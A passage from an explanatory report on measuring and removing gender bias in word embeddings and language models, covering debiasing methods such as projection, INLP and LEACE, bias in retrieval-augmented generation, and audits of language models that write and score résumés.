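| Llama 3 70B | 22.0 points | 9.9 points | 11.2 points | 0.94 and 0.94 |
| Falcon 40B | 29.5 points | 28.2 points | 27.1 points | 0.97 and 0.95 |

The table leaves out the fourth model, Mistral 7B, because its published results for instructions alone are identical to those of Llama 3 8B in every column, probably through a copying error.

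The correlations are very high, but they measure only whether the pattern across occupations stays the same. If the differences for three occupations fall from 40, 20 and −30 points to 20, 10 and −15, the correlation is exactly 1 even though every difference has halved. For Llama 3 70B, the average difference fell by more than half. The model's behaviour before prompting therefore predicts which occupations will be a problem much better than it predicts how large the problem will be.

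When the prompt contained no examples, adding a request to promote gender equality reduced the average for Llama 3 8B slightly, from 27.8 to 25.8 points, while an instruction to embrace misogyny raised it to 32.8. The correlations stayed at 0.92 or above for all the models. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) extended the work to prompts with 20 to 100 examples and to prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning, and still found correlations of at least 0.90. None of the prompts they tested for reducing bias worked consistently across models and tasks.

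Sivakumar and colleagues argue that earlier studies found weak relationships partly because they used different measures for the model and the application. That is plausible, but their method almost guarantees a closer match. Both measurements record the choices of one model on one set of sentences, so the score taken before prompting is already close to an application test. The persistence of associations through prompting is a good reason to test a model before building on it, but it doesn't show that a score computed from vectors would have predicted the outcome.

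Another difference is that Sivakumar and colleagues calculated their high correlations across occupations within each model, while Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared many embeddings with one another. A builder who wants to know which of two models will be fairer needs the comparison between models.

### Why a weak correlation can hide an effect

An embedding can affect an application even when intrinsic and extrinsic measures are only weakly correlated. In Prost's experiment, changing only the embedding changed the gap in the application, even though the gap was larger when the neutral words had weaker stereotypes.

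Noise in either measure weakens the correlation. If each has a reliability between 0 and 1, the usual formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If the true correlation between a measure of the embedding and a measure of the application's behaviour is 0.8, and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the observed correlation is only about 0.44. Low reliability is a realistic worry for contextual models. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) found that bias scores computed from embeddings depend heavily on the template sentences, the word lists and which of the model's vectors the researcher uses. They recommend avoiding embedding-based measures and testing applications instead.

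Extrinsic measures can be unstable too. Cao and colleagues generated text from the same GPT-2 model at two temperatures, and the share of negative sentences was 4.6% at one and 15.6% at the other. Orgad and Belinkov tested one biography classifier on the original test set and on a version with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. The total precision gap fell from 0.22 to 0.02, while the total true-positive-rate gap stayed almost the same. A correlation between an embedding measurement and the precision gap could therefore depend on the balance of men and women in the test set.

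A narrow range of scores has a similar effect. If the true correlation is 0.8 across a wide range of embeddings, a study of embeddings whose scores have a third of the standard deviation would find a correlation of about 0.41, assuming the relationship is linear with the same scatter. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found it hard to change the gender associations in Spanish by editing the text, partly because one English word often corresponds to several Spanish forms. Their Spanish results are therefore weaker evidence against a relationship than their English ones.

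### What vector measurements are still good for

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues still consider WEAT useful for describing stereotypes in collections of text, where there may be no application to test. Builders can reasonably use a list of the most gendered occupations in an embedding or model to decide which test examples to write first. The coreference and prompting experiments support this, because strong associations often appeared in the results for the same occupations. Tests should also go beyond the list, since labelled data can introduce disparities that the vectors don't contain.

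A probe is useful when a company wants to reuse a fine-tuned model for another task, because the last layer may be all that keeps the model from using gender. High compression is then a reason to test the new application especially carefully.

A team that regularly retrains one application could use a vector score as an early warning if it first checks the score against application tests on its own models. The check would need words from the team's own task, several versions of the embedding and enough random seeds to estimate the noise, and the team should repeat it after changing the algorithm or the training data. The relationship between the score and the application's behaviour may be closer in search systems that rank documents directly by vector similarity, where researchers have found it to be roughly linear. The team should test the final application even if the vector score is low.

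## Removing gender associations, and what remains afterwards

When tests show that an application treats men and women differently, its builders can change the embedding's training text, the training objective, the finished vectors or the application itself. Researchers call any such change debiasing, whether or not it works. Changing the text or the objective means training the embedding again. Correcting finished vectors takes much less computation and can also be done on an embedding that someone else trained, but the application may still use gender associations that the correction missed.

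### Swapping words in the text

Data swapping exchanges "she" with "he", "mother" with "father" and so on. *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* (2020) describes two versions. Lu and colleagues balance the text with swapped sentences. Hall Maudslay and colleagues make each substitution with a probability of 0.5, and they also swap paired male and female first names.

In the invented text used to explain PMI, "nurse" appeared with "she" 40 times and with "he" 10 times. Adding a copy of the text with the gendered words swapped makes it 50 times each. "She" and "he" also become equally common overall, so the PMI gap of 2.08 disappears. But "nurse" and "receptionist" still appear near many of the same gender-neutral words, which the swap doesn't change. The program also has to determine whether "her" should become "him" or "his", and it will produce some nonsense, such as sentences about pregnant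 men. In Spanish, it would have to change articles and adjectives too.

The best evidence from an application comes from the coreference experiments, where adding a gender-swapped copy of the system's own labelled text cut the WinoBias gap from 21.3 points to 5.9.

### Changing the training objective

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, introduced GN-GloVe, which reserves one number in each vector for gender. Dictionary definitions determine which words count as male, female or neutral. Training then minimises

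GloVe error − 0.8 × |Σ m − Σ f| + 0.8 × Σ (v · w)²

Here m and f are the reserved numbers of the male and female words, and the middle term pushes these numbers apart. In the last term, w is the rest of a neutral word's vector, and v is the average difference between male and female words in those remaining numbers. This term pushes gender out of the remaining numbers. Users can later keep the reserved number or drop it.

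The researchers tested the vectors in a coreference system on WinoBias Type 1 sentences, alongside vectors corrected by projection, which subtracts the gender direction after training:

| Vectors | F1, pro-stereotypical | F1, anti-stereotypical | Gap | F1, ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 76.2 | 46.0 | 30.2 | 66.5 |
| GloVe with projection | 70.6 | 54.9 | 15.7 | 66.2 |
| GN-GloVe | 72.4 | 51.9 | 20.5 | 66.2 |
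| GN-GloVe without the reserved number | 70.0 | 53.9 | 16.1 | 65.9 |

Both methods roughly halved the gap with almost no loss of performance on ordinary text, but projection required no retraining. Shin, Song and colleagues (2020) note in *Neutralizing Gender Bias in Word Embeddings with Latent Disentanglement and Counterfactual Generation* that learning new vectors from a large collection of text can be difficult and expensive. The results in the table give little reason to do so for this application.

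### Subtracting the gender direction

Projection removes the part of a word's vector that lies along the gender direction g:

new w = w − (w · g) × g

In the invented vocabulary, "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8) and g is (−0.71, 0.71). Their dot product is 0.14, and 0.14 × g is (−0.1, 0.1). Subtracting this from "nurse" leaves (0.7, 0.7), or (0.71, 0.71) after rescaling to length 1. The cosine of "nurse" was 0.6 with "man" and 0.8 with "woman", and is now 0.71 with both. "Engineer" ends up at the same point, because only one of the two dimensions is left. With 300 dimensions, 299 would remain in which the two words can differ.

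Bolukbasi and colleagues, who proposed the method, add a step for pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". They replace the parts of the two vectors outside the gender direction with their average, so that the words differ only in gender and "babysit" is equally close to both. This loses some real distinctions, since people "grandfather" a regulation but never "grandmother" one. A softer version changes the original similarities less, but it also removed less of the stereotyping.

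Removing gender associations from the Google News vectors reduced the share of the top 150 analogies that crowd workers called stereotyped from 19% to 6%. "He is to doctor as she is to …" now gave "physician" instead of "nurse", which is about as neutral as an answer can be when the software is not allowed to return "doctor". Accuracy on ordinary analogies stayed at 57.0%. Shin and colleagues also found small losses in performance in English, of 0.66% in identifying parts of speech and less than 0.01% in recognising names of people and places.

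In Spanish, however, projection lowered the vectors' accuracy from 71% to 42% on a task of choosing which of four word pairs best matched the difference between "he" and "she". The right answer was always a pair like "waiter" and "waitress".

### Which words to exempt

Some words have to keep their gender associations. A translation system, for example, has to represent "queen" as a word for a woman. Projection would turn both "man" (1, 0) and "woman" (0, 1) into (0.5, 0.5), and it would remove most of the difference between "king" and "queen".

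Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore exempted words whose definitions specify a gender. They chose 218 such words with the help of a dictionary, then trained a linear classifier to find similar ones among the 3 million entries, which gave a list of 6,449. The list contains obvious errors. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that it includes "wolf cub" and "au lait" but not "godfather".

Because of these errors, projection with this list preserved only 16.5% of the strong gender-appropriate analogies but 80.0% of the strong biased ones, the opposite of what the method is meant to do. This result is compatible with the fall from 19% to 6% because the tests differed. Bolukbasi and colleagues generated new analogies after the correction and judged the top 150, whereas Ethayarajh and colleagues checked whether known analogies still held. A stereotyped analogy can still hold without ranking in the new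 top 150.

Ethayarajh and colleagues kept the projection but replaced the list with a rule for choosing which words to project. They computed one direction from pairs that differ by definition, such as "man" and "woman", and another from stereotyped pairs, such as "doctor" and "midwife". They projected a word only if its absolute RIPA was larger along the stereotyped direction than along the definitional one. For example, "queen" would keep its gender association if it scored 0.8 on the definitional direction and 0.3 on the stereotyped one, while "nurse" would lose its association if it scored 0.4 on the definitional direction and 0.6 on the stereotyped one. The rule preserved 94.9% of the strong appropriate analogies and 36.7% of the biased ones.

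Changing only the choice of words produced a large improvement. But the rule needs examples of stereotyped pairs, and it may work less well on stereotypes unlike those examples. More than a third of the strong biased analogies also remained.

### A proof that it works, and words that still cluster

Ethayarajh and colleagues also proved that projection can give the same result as training on unbiased text. Suppose SGNS fits its co-occurrence table perfectly. The table's entry for "nurse" and "man" is then nurse · man′, where man′ is the neighbour vector of "man". The text treats the two genders alike, as far as "nurse" is concerned, if

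nurse · (man′ − woman′) = 0

The proof assumes that the neighbour vectors are a scaled copy of the word vectors, so this is the same as

nurse · (man − woman) = 0

Projection makes "nurse" perpendicular to man − woman, so the condition holds. With ten pairs, the method has to remove every direction their differences span, up to ten in all. The proof also requires the vectors to keep their original lengths until after the projection. Bolukbasi and colleagues rescaled the vectors first and removed a single direction, so the proof doesn't strictly cover their method.

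In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) measured how much gender information remains after projection. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words in the original Google News vectors, excluding words like "mother", and grouped their corrected vectors into two clusters without using gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original gender associations 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the correction. For GN-GloVe the figure was 85.6%. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the original gender associations of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy after projection and 96.5% for GN-GloVe.

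An invented example shows how the proof and these results can both be true. Let the first number in each vector be gender and the second be "caring":

| | Before projection | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.5, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |
| nanny | (0.6, 0.7) | (0, 0.7) |
| engineer | (−0.4, −0.6) | (0, −0.6) |
| mechanic | (−0.5, −0.7) | (0, −0.7) |

After projection, none of the four words is closer to one gender, as the proof requires, but the second number still separates them perfectly. The proof covers only a word's relation to the chosen pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that a correction based on "man" and "woman" guarantees nothing about "policeman" and "policewoman", and suggest that this may explain the clusters. Their proof also assumes a perfect fit, which short vectors don't give. Even a perfect fit would probably leave clusters, because in a text that mentioned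 nurses equally often with men and women, "nurse" and "nanny" would still both appear near words about caring.

Gonen and Goldberg worry about this. A résumé classifier trained on biased past decisions could learn to lower the scores of résumés that contain "receptionist" and then do the same for "nanny", without ever using a pronoun. The 92.5% figure doesn't measure that harm, because words also cluster when they share a subject, and the test can't separate a stereotype from a shared subject when the two go together. It does show that a classifier may still be able to find gender in words that score low on the gender direction.

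### Removing more than one direction

If gender isn't confined to one direction, a method can remove several. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) do this with iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors, project out the direction it uses, and repeat on what is left until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

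On GloVe vectors, 35 rounds of removal reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 100% to 49.3%. Removing ten directions found this way reduced it to 54.4%, while removing ten differences between pairs like "woman" and "man" reduced it only to 80.7%. Word pairs chosen by people are evidently a poor guide to where an embedding encodes gender. After all 35 rounds, a small neural network could still recover gender with 85.0% accuracy, but another kind of nonlinear classifier did no better than chance, so failing to find gender with one classifier doesn't prove that it has gone.

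They also tested INLP on the *Bias in Bios* biographies. Instead of correcting single words, they corrected the representation of the whole biography and then trained the occupation classifier on the result. The gap below is the square root of the average squared true-positive-rate gap:

| Representation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 78.2% | 80.1% | 20.3 points | 12.4 points |
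| fastText | 78.1% | 73.0% | 18.4 points | 8.9 points |
| BERT | 80.9% | 75.2% | 18.4 points | 9.5 points |

This is some of the strongest evidence for any correction to vectors. The gap fell by about half for fastText and BERT even though the biographies still contained names and pronouns, but accuracy fell by 5 or 6 points. The method was also broad, using 150 classifiers for fastText and 300 for BERT, each of which can remove a dimension.

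Removing information about a group lowers accuracy more when the group and the right answer are closely linked. In an experiment on the sentiment of tweets in African-American and standard American English, the researchers varied the share of positive tweets that were in African-American English. INLP lowered accuracy from 76% to 75% when that share was 50%, and from 84% to 67% when it was 80%. At 80%, the gap between the groups also fell from 45 points to 15. Some of the lost accuracy had presumably come from using the dialect as a shortcut.

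Many of INLP's rounds may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) describes a single projection that keeps linear classifiers from detecting gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP do, and changes the rest of the embedding space less. INLP still got better WEAT scores.

### What LEACE guarantees

*LEACE* (2023) explains why one projection can be enough. It proves that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the groups have the same average vector. "Better" here means a lower average loss, for the usual kinds of loss function used in training. With two groups, making the averages equal takes only one direction, and LEACE calculates it directly:

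new x = x − W⁺PW(x − average of x)

W rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the direction linked to gender, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. This correction changes the vectors least of all the linear corrections that make the averages equal.

The guarantee does not extend to nonlinear classifiers. Suppose one number in the vector is always 0 for men and is −1 or 1 equally often for women. Its average is 0 for both groups, so a linear classifier learns nothing useful from it, but a nonlinear classifier can always tell the groups apart by checking whether the number is 0.

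*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that equal average scores for women and men don't ensure that the two groups rank equally. If three women score −1, −1 and 2 and three men all score 0, the averages are equal, but the man scores higher in six of the nine possible pairings. This matters for a shortlist, which depends on who ranks above whom.

The same paper distinguishes removing an attribute from the whole dataset and removing it within each class of the task. In an invented set of 100 surgeons and 100 nurses, one number in the vector takes these values:

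| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons | 0 (20 people) | 0.6 (80 people) |
| Nurses | 1 (80 people) | 1.6 (20 people) |

The average is 0.8 for both women and men, so overall the data pass the test. But the true-positive-rate gap compares men and women within each occupation, where the number separates them perfectly. Ravfogel and colleagues had already noticed this problem, so in the biography experiment they trained each gender classifier on people from one randomly chosen occupation.

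### Editing a language model's weights

In the prompting experiments, asking large language models to be fair changed little. *GRADIEND* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2025) changes the model's weights instead, so the model needs no extra correction step when it runs.

Their method uses sentences with a gap for a pronoun, where a name such as "Alice" determines the right pronoun. For each sentence they compute two gradients, which are the weight adjustments that would make the model more likely to answer "she" or "he" respectively. A small network compresses the gradient for the right pronoun into a single number, then uses that number to predict the difference between the two gradients. The number is near 1 for one gender and near −1 for the other. The second half of the network can then turn any chosen number into a change to the weights. They tried 240 combinations of number and step size and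 kept the one that best balanced the two pronouns without damaging the model's general language ability.

They compared the methods on seven models using two bias tests. StereoSet checks whether a model prefers stereotypical sentences, and SEAT is a version of WEAT for contextual models. A higher score means a better average rank:

| Method | Rank score |
|---|---|
| GRADIEND and INLP together | 0.88 |
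| INLP | 0.67 |
| GRADIEND | 0.46 |
| Data swapping (models other than Llama) | 0.44 |
| LEACE | 0.36 |
| GRADIEND, deliberately biased towards women | 0.36 |
| GRADIEND, deliberately biased towards men | 0.32 |
| Unmodified model | 0.17 |

The combination is clearly the best on these tests, and it lowered scores on three measures of language ability by less than 2 points each. But the tests look unreliable, because models that the researchers had deliberately biased ranked about level with LEACE and well above the models they started from. The ranks also don't show how large the improvements were. None of these results involve an application's decisions about people, so a builder can't conclude from them that GRADIEND would make a shortlist fairer.

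### Corrected vectors in an application

In the biography experiment by Prost and colleagues, removing the gender direction from only the neutral words widened the true-positive-rate gap, while removing it from every word, including "she" and "he", narrowed the gap. A translation system needs to keep the difference between "she" and "he", but an occupation classifier has little use for it, so its builders can remove it.

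Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can It Go?*, ran a broader test at the universities of Antwerp and Leuven. They compared ordinary BERT with three corrected versions. One had further training on swapped text. Another, Context-debias, had training that made words like "nurse" perpendicular to words like "she". The last, Sent-debias, applies projection to the vector of a whole sentence. They then trained each version to recognise 14 occupations, using the original biographies, biographies without gendered words, or the originals plus swapped copies. These are the true-positive-rate gaps:

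| Model | Original biographies | Gendered words deleted | Swapped copies added |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 13.5 points | 12.5 points | 12.2 points |
| BERT trained on swapped text | 13.2 points | 12.3 points | 11.6 points |
| Context-debias | 14.0 points | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Sent-debias | 13.2 points | 13.2 points | 12.1 points |

None of the corrections to the language model made a real difference by itself. Tokpo and colleagues conclude that changing the application's training data helps much more, which agrees with what Steed and colleagues found about fine-tuning data. That conclusion is a bit too strong for the biographies, where results varied by 2 or 3 points between test runs, more than most of the improvements. It is better supported for detecting toxic comments, where the gap in false alarms between comments about men and about women fell from 11.8 points to 7.6 with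 gendered words deleted and 6.5 with swapped copies. With the three corrected models, the gap stayed between 10.8 and 12.8 points on the original comments.

Sent-debias did make the classifier much less sensitive to gendered words such as "she" and "he". When the researchers swapped these words in a test biography, the predicted probability changed by 5.1 points on average with ordinary BERT and by only 0.7 points with Sent-debias. Yet the gap between real men and women was as large as before, so most of it must come from something in the biographies other than these words.

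A probe suggests why these corrections achieve so little. A classifier trained on words like "mother" and "father" correctly identified the stereotypical gender of words like "nurse" 78% of the time before Sent-debias and 76% afterwards. Its confidence fell much further, from an average of 20 points away from even odds to 2 points. The differences had become tiny but still pointed the same way, and an application can compensate for their size by giving them a large weight.

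Correcting vectors sometimes helps, since projection halved the gap in coreference resolution. That task matches a pronoun with an occupation, and projection removes exactly that link, whereas a biography contains many other words that hint at gender. INLP reduced the gap for biographies too, but it used biographies with gender labels to learn what to remove, one occupation at a time, and the researchers did not train BERT further afterwards. A builder who wants to correct vectors should probably follow this approach by fitting the correction to the application's own data and applying it just before the final classifier.

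### Changing the decisions

The remaining option is to leave the model unchanged and change how the application uses its scores. In the earlier shortlisting example, with a threshold of 0.8 for everyone, the application shortlists 40% of the suitable men and 20% of the suitable women. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 for women raises their figure to 40%. This closes the gap that an audit would measure and needs no retraining.

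Using different thresholds for men and women requires knowing each applicant's gender and may be illegal under employment law. Setting the thresholds also requires labelled examples of suitable applicants from both groups, and if past recruiters undervalued women, the labels will too. The company would have to recalculate the thresholds whenever it retrained the model or the pool of applicants changed.

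Constraining a whole set of decisions together, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues did with predictions about photographs, avoids separate thresholds. But the method needs many predictions to compare with a target proportion, so it can't correct decisions made one applicant at a time, and somebody still has to choose the target.

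## Auditing present-day search, résumé ranking and hiring systems

A recruiter's search tool may turn a query such as "software engineer" and every résumé on file into vectors, then rank the résumés by similarity to the query. Unlike a classifier, such a tool has no training step in which it might learn to ignore gender, so a gender association in the vectors can directly change the ranking.

In an invented example, the first number in each vector stands for engineering skill and the second for gender, with positive values for women. The query is (0.9, −0.2) because the training text associated engineers with men. Anna's résumé is (0.80, 0.10) and Paul's is (0.78, −0.10). Their dot products with the query are 0.70 for Anna and 0.72 for Paul, so Paul ranks first although Anna has slightly more skill. If Paul's skill were 0.70, he would score 0.65 and rank second. The association changes the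 order only when applicants have similar qualifications, as many applicants for a popular vacancy do.

In an early audit of résumé ranking, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) treated candidate selection as a document search and tested three language models on nine occupations, for 27 tests in total. Résumés with men's names did better in 14 tests and those with women's names in 3, while the other 10 showed no difference. These counts don't show how large the gaps were. Their summary for Brookings, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, adds that the disparities did not necessarily follow the make-up of each occupation's workforce. An auditor therefore can't rely on employment statistics to predict which gender such a system favours.

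Race made a bigger difference than gender in the same experiment. Names associated with white people did better in 85.1% of the racial comparisons. A gender test that compares "Emily" with "Jamal" would mix the effects of race and gender, so the male and female names in an audit need the same racial associations.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

Many current systems pass search results to a language model instead of showing them to the user. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an embedding model finds stored documents whose vectors are close to the question's, and the language model writes an answer with those documents in its prompt. Gender bias in the answer can come from the stored documents, the embedding model or the language model.

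Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, measured how gender bias in document retrieval and in a language model combine in a full system. Each of their 145 test questions, such as a request for a famous athlete who has broken many records, could be answered correctly with a man or a woman. They scored the retrieved documents, the language model's answers without retrieval, and the full system's answers. The score was the share of results about women minus the share about men, so −1 means only men and 1 means only women.

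All six language models leaned male on their own, with scores from −0.51 to −0.67. The embedding model, GTE-base, scored −0.25. Combining each language model with GTE-base for retrieval gave scores from −0.51 to −0.66. The male lean grew in Llama 8B, from −0.52 to −0.62, but shrank in Llama 70B, from −0.61 to −0.56. The separate scores did not predict whether combining the models would strengthen or weaken the lean.

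The researchers then trained 120 variants of the embedding model, 60 for gender and 60 for a parallel experiment on political leanings. For gender, the training moved questions closer to documents about women and further from documents about men. To preserve the model's general search ability, many of the runs changed only its last few layers or mixed the new weights with the old ones. The researchers chose 20 gender variants that covered the whole range of scores and connected each to the six language models. The system's score followed a roughly straight line:

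system score = s × embedding model's score + language model's score + e

Here s is the sensitivity, or how much of a change in retrieval reaches the answers. The last term, e, covers everything else, such as irrelevant or badly written documents.

In the published scores for Llama 405B, the system scored −0.64 with the original embedding model, which itself scored −0.25. With an embedding model at 0.32, the system's bias disappeared. Raising the embedding model's score by 0.57 therefore raised the system's by 0.64, a sensitivity of about 1.1. If the relationship is linear, a neutral embedding model would still have left the system at about −0.36, so offsetting the language model's bias required an embedding model biased in the opposite direction. The embedding model has 109 million parameters, compared with 405 billion for Llama 405B, so adjusting it takes much less compute than adjusting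 the language model.

Removing the lean also did little harm to search quality. A standard measure of whether the top result is relevant was between 0.519 and 0.528 for the variants that removed the lean, compared with 0.526 for the original. Kim and colleagues also tried projection, but fine-tuning preserved more of the model's usefulness.

A builder can't get the right offset from the formula alone. If e were zero, Llama 405B would have needed an embedding model at about 0.51 rather than 0.32. The builder has to find the value by testing several variants with the intended language model, documents and questions. Testing is also needed because the same language models were much less sensitive to the embedding model in the political experiment, and their sensitivity varied more from one model to another.

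This linear relationship does not show that WEAT can replace testing, because the embedding model's score comes from counting the documents it retrieves and so already measures behaviour. The score also depends on the document collection. The unmodified GTE-base scored −0.52 on the validation documents and −0.25 on the final test documents. When the researchers varied the share of documents about women in a small collection, the answers changed accordingly for the original embedding model and for the one that removed the lean, but not for a heavily retrained variant. Small changes to a balanced collection did not require a new embedding model.

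Favouring women in retrieval is harder to justify for job applicants than for famous athletes. Kim's questions have equally correct answers of both genders, so favouring women makes no answer wrong. But résumés differ in relevance to the job, and an embedding model trained to prefer women would rank some women above better-qualified men. Each part of a hiring system needs its own measurement, and replacing one part with a neutral version may not make the whole system neutral.

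### Language models that write and score résumés

Many recruitment tools now give the whole résumé to a large language model and ask for a score. Each token still starts as a vector, but many layers then transform it, and the model's later training and the employer's instructions also affect the score. In the biography experiments, fine-tuning data alone could produce most of a disparity. An employer who rents access to a commercial model can't replace its token vectors and rerun the test, so it is hard to tell how much of a gap came from those vectors. The employer can still change the résumé or the instructions and see how the score changes.

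The broadest experiment of this kind for gender is *Automating inequality?*, published in *PNAS* on November 16, 2026. It covers both job seekers' use of language models to write résumés and employers' use of them to choose among résumés. In the project's preregistration, *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, Elass (2024) planned to describe the job seeker to the model as a woman, as a man, or without mentioning gender.

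*Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the final experiment used OpenAI's GPT 5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.1, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2. The models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations in the American labour market, 60 for each combination of model and occupation. The researchers changed only the job seeker's gender in the request, then had the models score the candidates and recommend a salary.

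The differences began in the writing, with women's résumés putting more emphasis on friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which seldom lead to promotion. The researchers deleted names, pronouns and other direct references to gender and trained a separate classifier on the remaining text. It identified the intended gender 81% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the real biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues used. The two tests differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but a language model that is told the gender and has to invent most of the details can easily fill them with stereotypes.

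*Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* describes the language of a résumé as a rich source of clues about gender. It cites a finding that women who used less feminine language in cover letters were less likely to get jobs in male-dominated fields.

The scores and salaries showed these gaps:

| Outcome | Women compared with men |
|---|---|
| Score, occupations with at most 10% women | about 2.7% lower |
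| Score, occupations with more than 80% women | higher by a similar amount |
| Score, all occupations together | almost equal |
| Chance of passing the first cut, occupations with under 10% women | 4.8 percentage points lower |
| Recommended salary when the prompt stated the gender | 1.6% lower on average |

To find the cause, the researchers examined the stated gender and the wording separately. In a hypothetical example, a résumé written for a man scores 80 when the prompt labels the candidate a man and 79 when it labels the candidate a woman. A résumé written for a woman with the same background scores 78 when the prompt labels her a woman. Of her 2-point disadvantage, 1 point comes from the label and 1 from the wording. The researchers found both effects in their study. An audit that only swaps the name on a fixed résumé measures the effect of the label but not that of the wording.

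A cut-off can turn a 2.7% gap in scores into a larger gap in pass rates. Suppose men's scores are spread evenly from 60 to 100 and each woman scores 2.7% less than a man with the same qualifications. With a cut-off of 80, 50% of the men and 44.5% of the women pass. As with the surgeons' biographies, the ratio of the two rates matters more than the difference. If women's pass rate is 4.8 percentage points below men's, women pass about nine-tenths as often as men when 50% of men pass, but only about half as often when 10% do.

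### When equal averages mislead

The almost equal average score is compatible with bias against women in some jobs and against men in others. Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI at Toulouse Business School, makes this point in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026). He argues that a system can look fair on average without being fair in any single occupation. An invented employer with 2,000 applicants for two jobs shows how completely an average can hide the problem:

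| | Men applying | Women applying | Men who pass | Women who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricians | 900 | 100 | 50% | 45% |
| Nurses | 100 | 900 | 45% | 50% |
| Both jobs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 49.5% | 49.5% |

The minority gender in each job loses 5 points, yet the totals are identical. The totals would not help a woman who has applied to be an electrician. An employer that hires mostly for technical jobs has even less reason to rely on an average over the whole labour market, because it rarely hires for the occupations in which the model favours women.

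The salary recommendations did not even out in the same way. The average gap was about $79 out of $5,000 a month, and it could reach about $186 in occupations where men's and women's real pay differs most. Carrasco Farré notes that this is far below the real pay gap. But a woman who takes the recommendation as objective may ask for less and never learn that the model would have recommended more for a man.

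Asking the model to be neutral changed almost nothing, although in Carrasco Farré's experience many companies rely on such instructions. Asking it to favour women raised their scores by more than 20% regardless of occupation, several times the gap that such an instruction would be meant to correct. Giving the model more detail about education and experience made the résumés it wrote less stereotyped but did not remove the bias in its scoring. The detail presumably helped by leaving the model less to invent, whereas a model scoring a résumé reacts to information already there.

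The results also depended on how the researchers indicated the candidate's gender. When they used names instead of stating it directly, five of the six models still recommended lower salaries for women in occupations with large pay gaps, but GPT 5.4 did the opposite. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) concludes that results from one experimental setup can't describe every hiring tool.

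Because gender was assigned at random, these experiments give strong evidence that it caused the differences, but much weaker evidence about how many women lose real jobs. The résumés were synthetic and in English, the labour market was American, and no employer acted on the scores. A human recruiter might correct a small gap, or might never see the candidates below the cutoff.

### Why other audits disagree

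Some earlier studies found that language models favored female candidates. An and colleagues had five leading models score about 361,000 résumés. The models gave higher scores to women and lower scores to Black men, so the effect of gender can't be separated neatly from the effect of race (summarized in *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases*, VoxDev, 2025). In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (2026), Rozado gave 22 models pairs of CVs, one with a male first name and one with a female first name. The models chose the CV with the female name more often.

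By contrast, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) found that most models tended to choose men, especially for better-paid jobs. They took 332,044 real online job advertisements from India and asked several mid-sized open models whether an equally qualified man or woman should get the interview. The share of interviews that went to women ranged from 1.4% to 87.3% across models. A gender-blind choice would give about 50%.

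Carrasco Farré thinks earlier studies contradicted one another because the gender gap runs in opposite directions in different occupations. That is probably part of the explanation. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi also found that women did worse in male-dominated occupations and better in female-dominated ones, so a different mix of jobs would change their average. But the range from 1.4% to 87.3% must come from the models or from how they respond to that particular prompt, because the advertisements, and therefore the occupations, were the same.

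Results also depend on whether a model scores applicants separately or chooses between them. A model that scores them separately can give two equally good applicants 80 points each. When it has to choose between an equally qualified man and woman, it has only gender to decide by, so a slight preference can settle every choice. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's test exposes such a preference well but is less informative about employers whose candidates differ in experience. Rozado's pairs of CVs are closer to a real comparison, but most models also favoured whichever candidate was presented first.

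Suppose a hypothetical model, asked to choose between a man's CV and a woman's, picks the woman 70% of the time when her CV comes first and 44% when it comes second. The average, 57%, shows a moderate preference for women. A tester who always put the woman first would report 70%, while one who always put her second would report a preference for men. Testing each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes this problem.

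Developers' attempts to correct a bias may also go too far. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) call this "overdebiasing" in *JobFair*. In their tests, seven of ten models scored men lower than women in at least one industry. A test that covers more industries has more chances to find such a gap by accident, but the result does show that an auditor should look for gaps against men as well as women.

Evidence from outside the United States also supports the finding that gender bias depends on occupation. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) created more than 14,000 CVs to represent the Mexican labour market in six kinds of occupation, then changed only the name and stated gender on each. Women's CVs for truck driver jobs scored higher when changed to men's, and men's CVs for nursing and primary school teaching jobs scored higher when changed to women's. However, the model preferred women for chief financial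 officer, contrary to the usual stereotype, so job stereotypes are a reasonable guide to what to test first but can't replace testing.

### Age and experience

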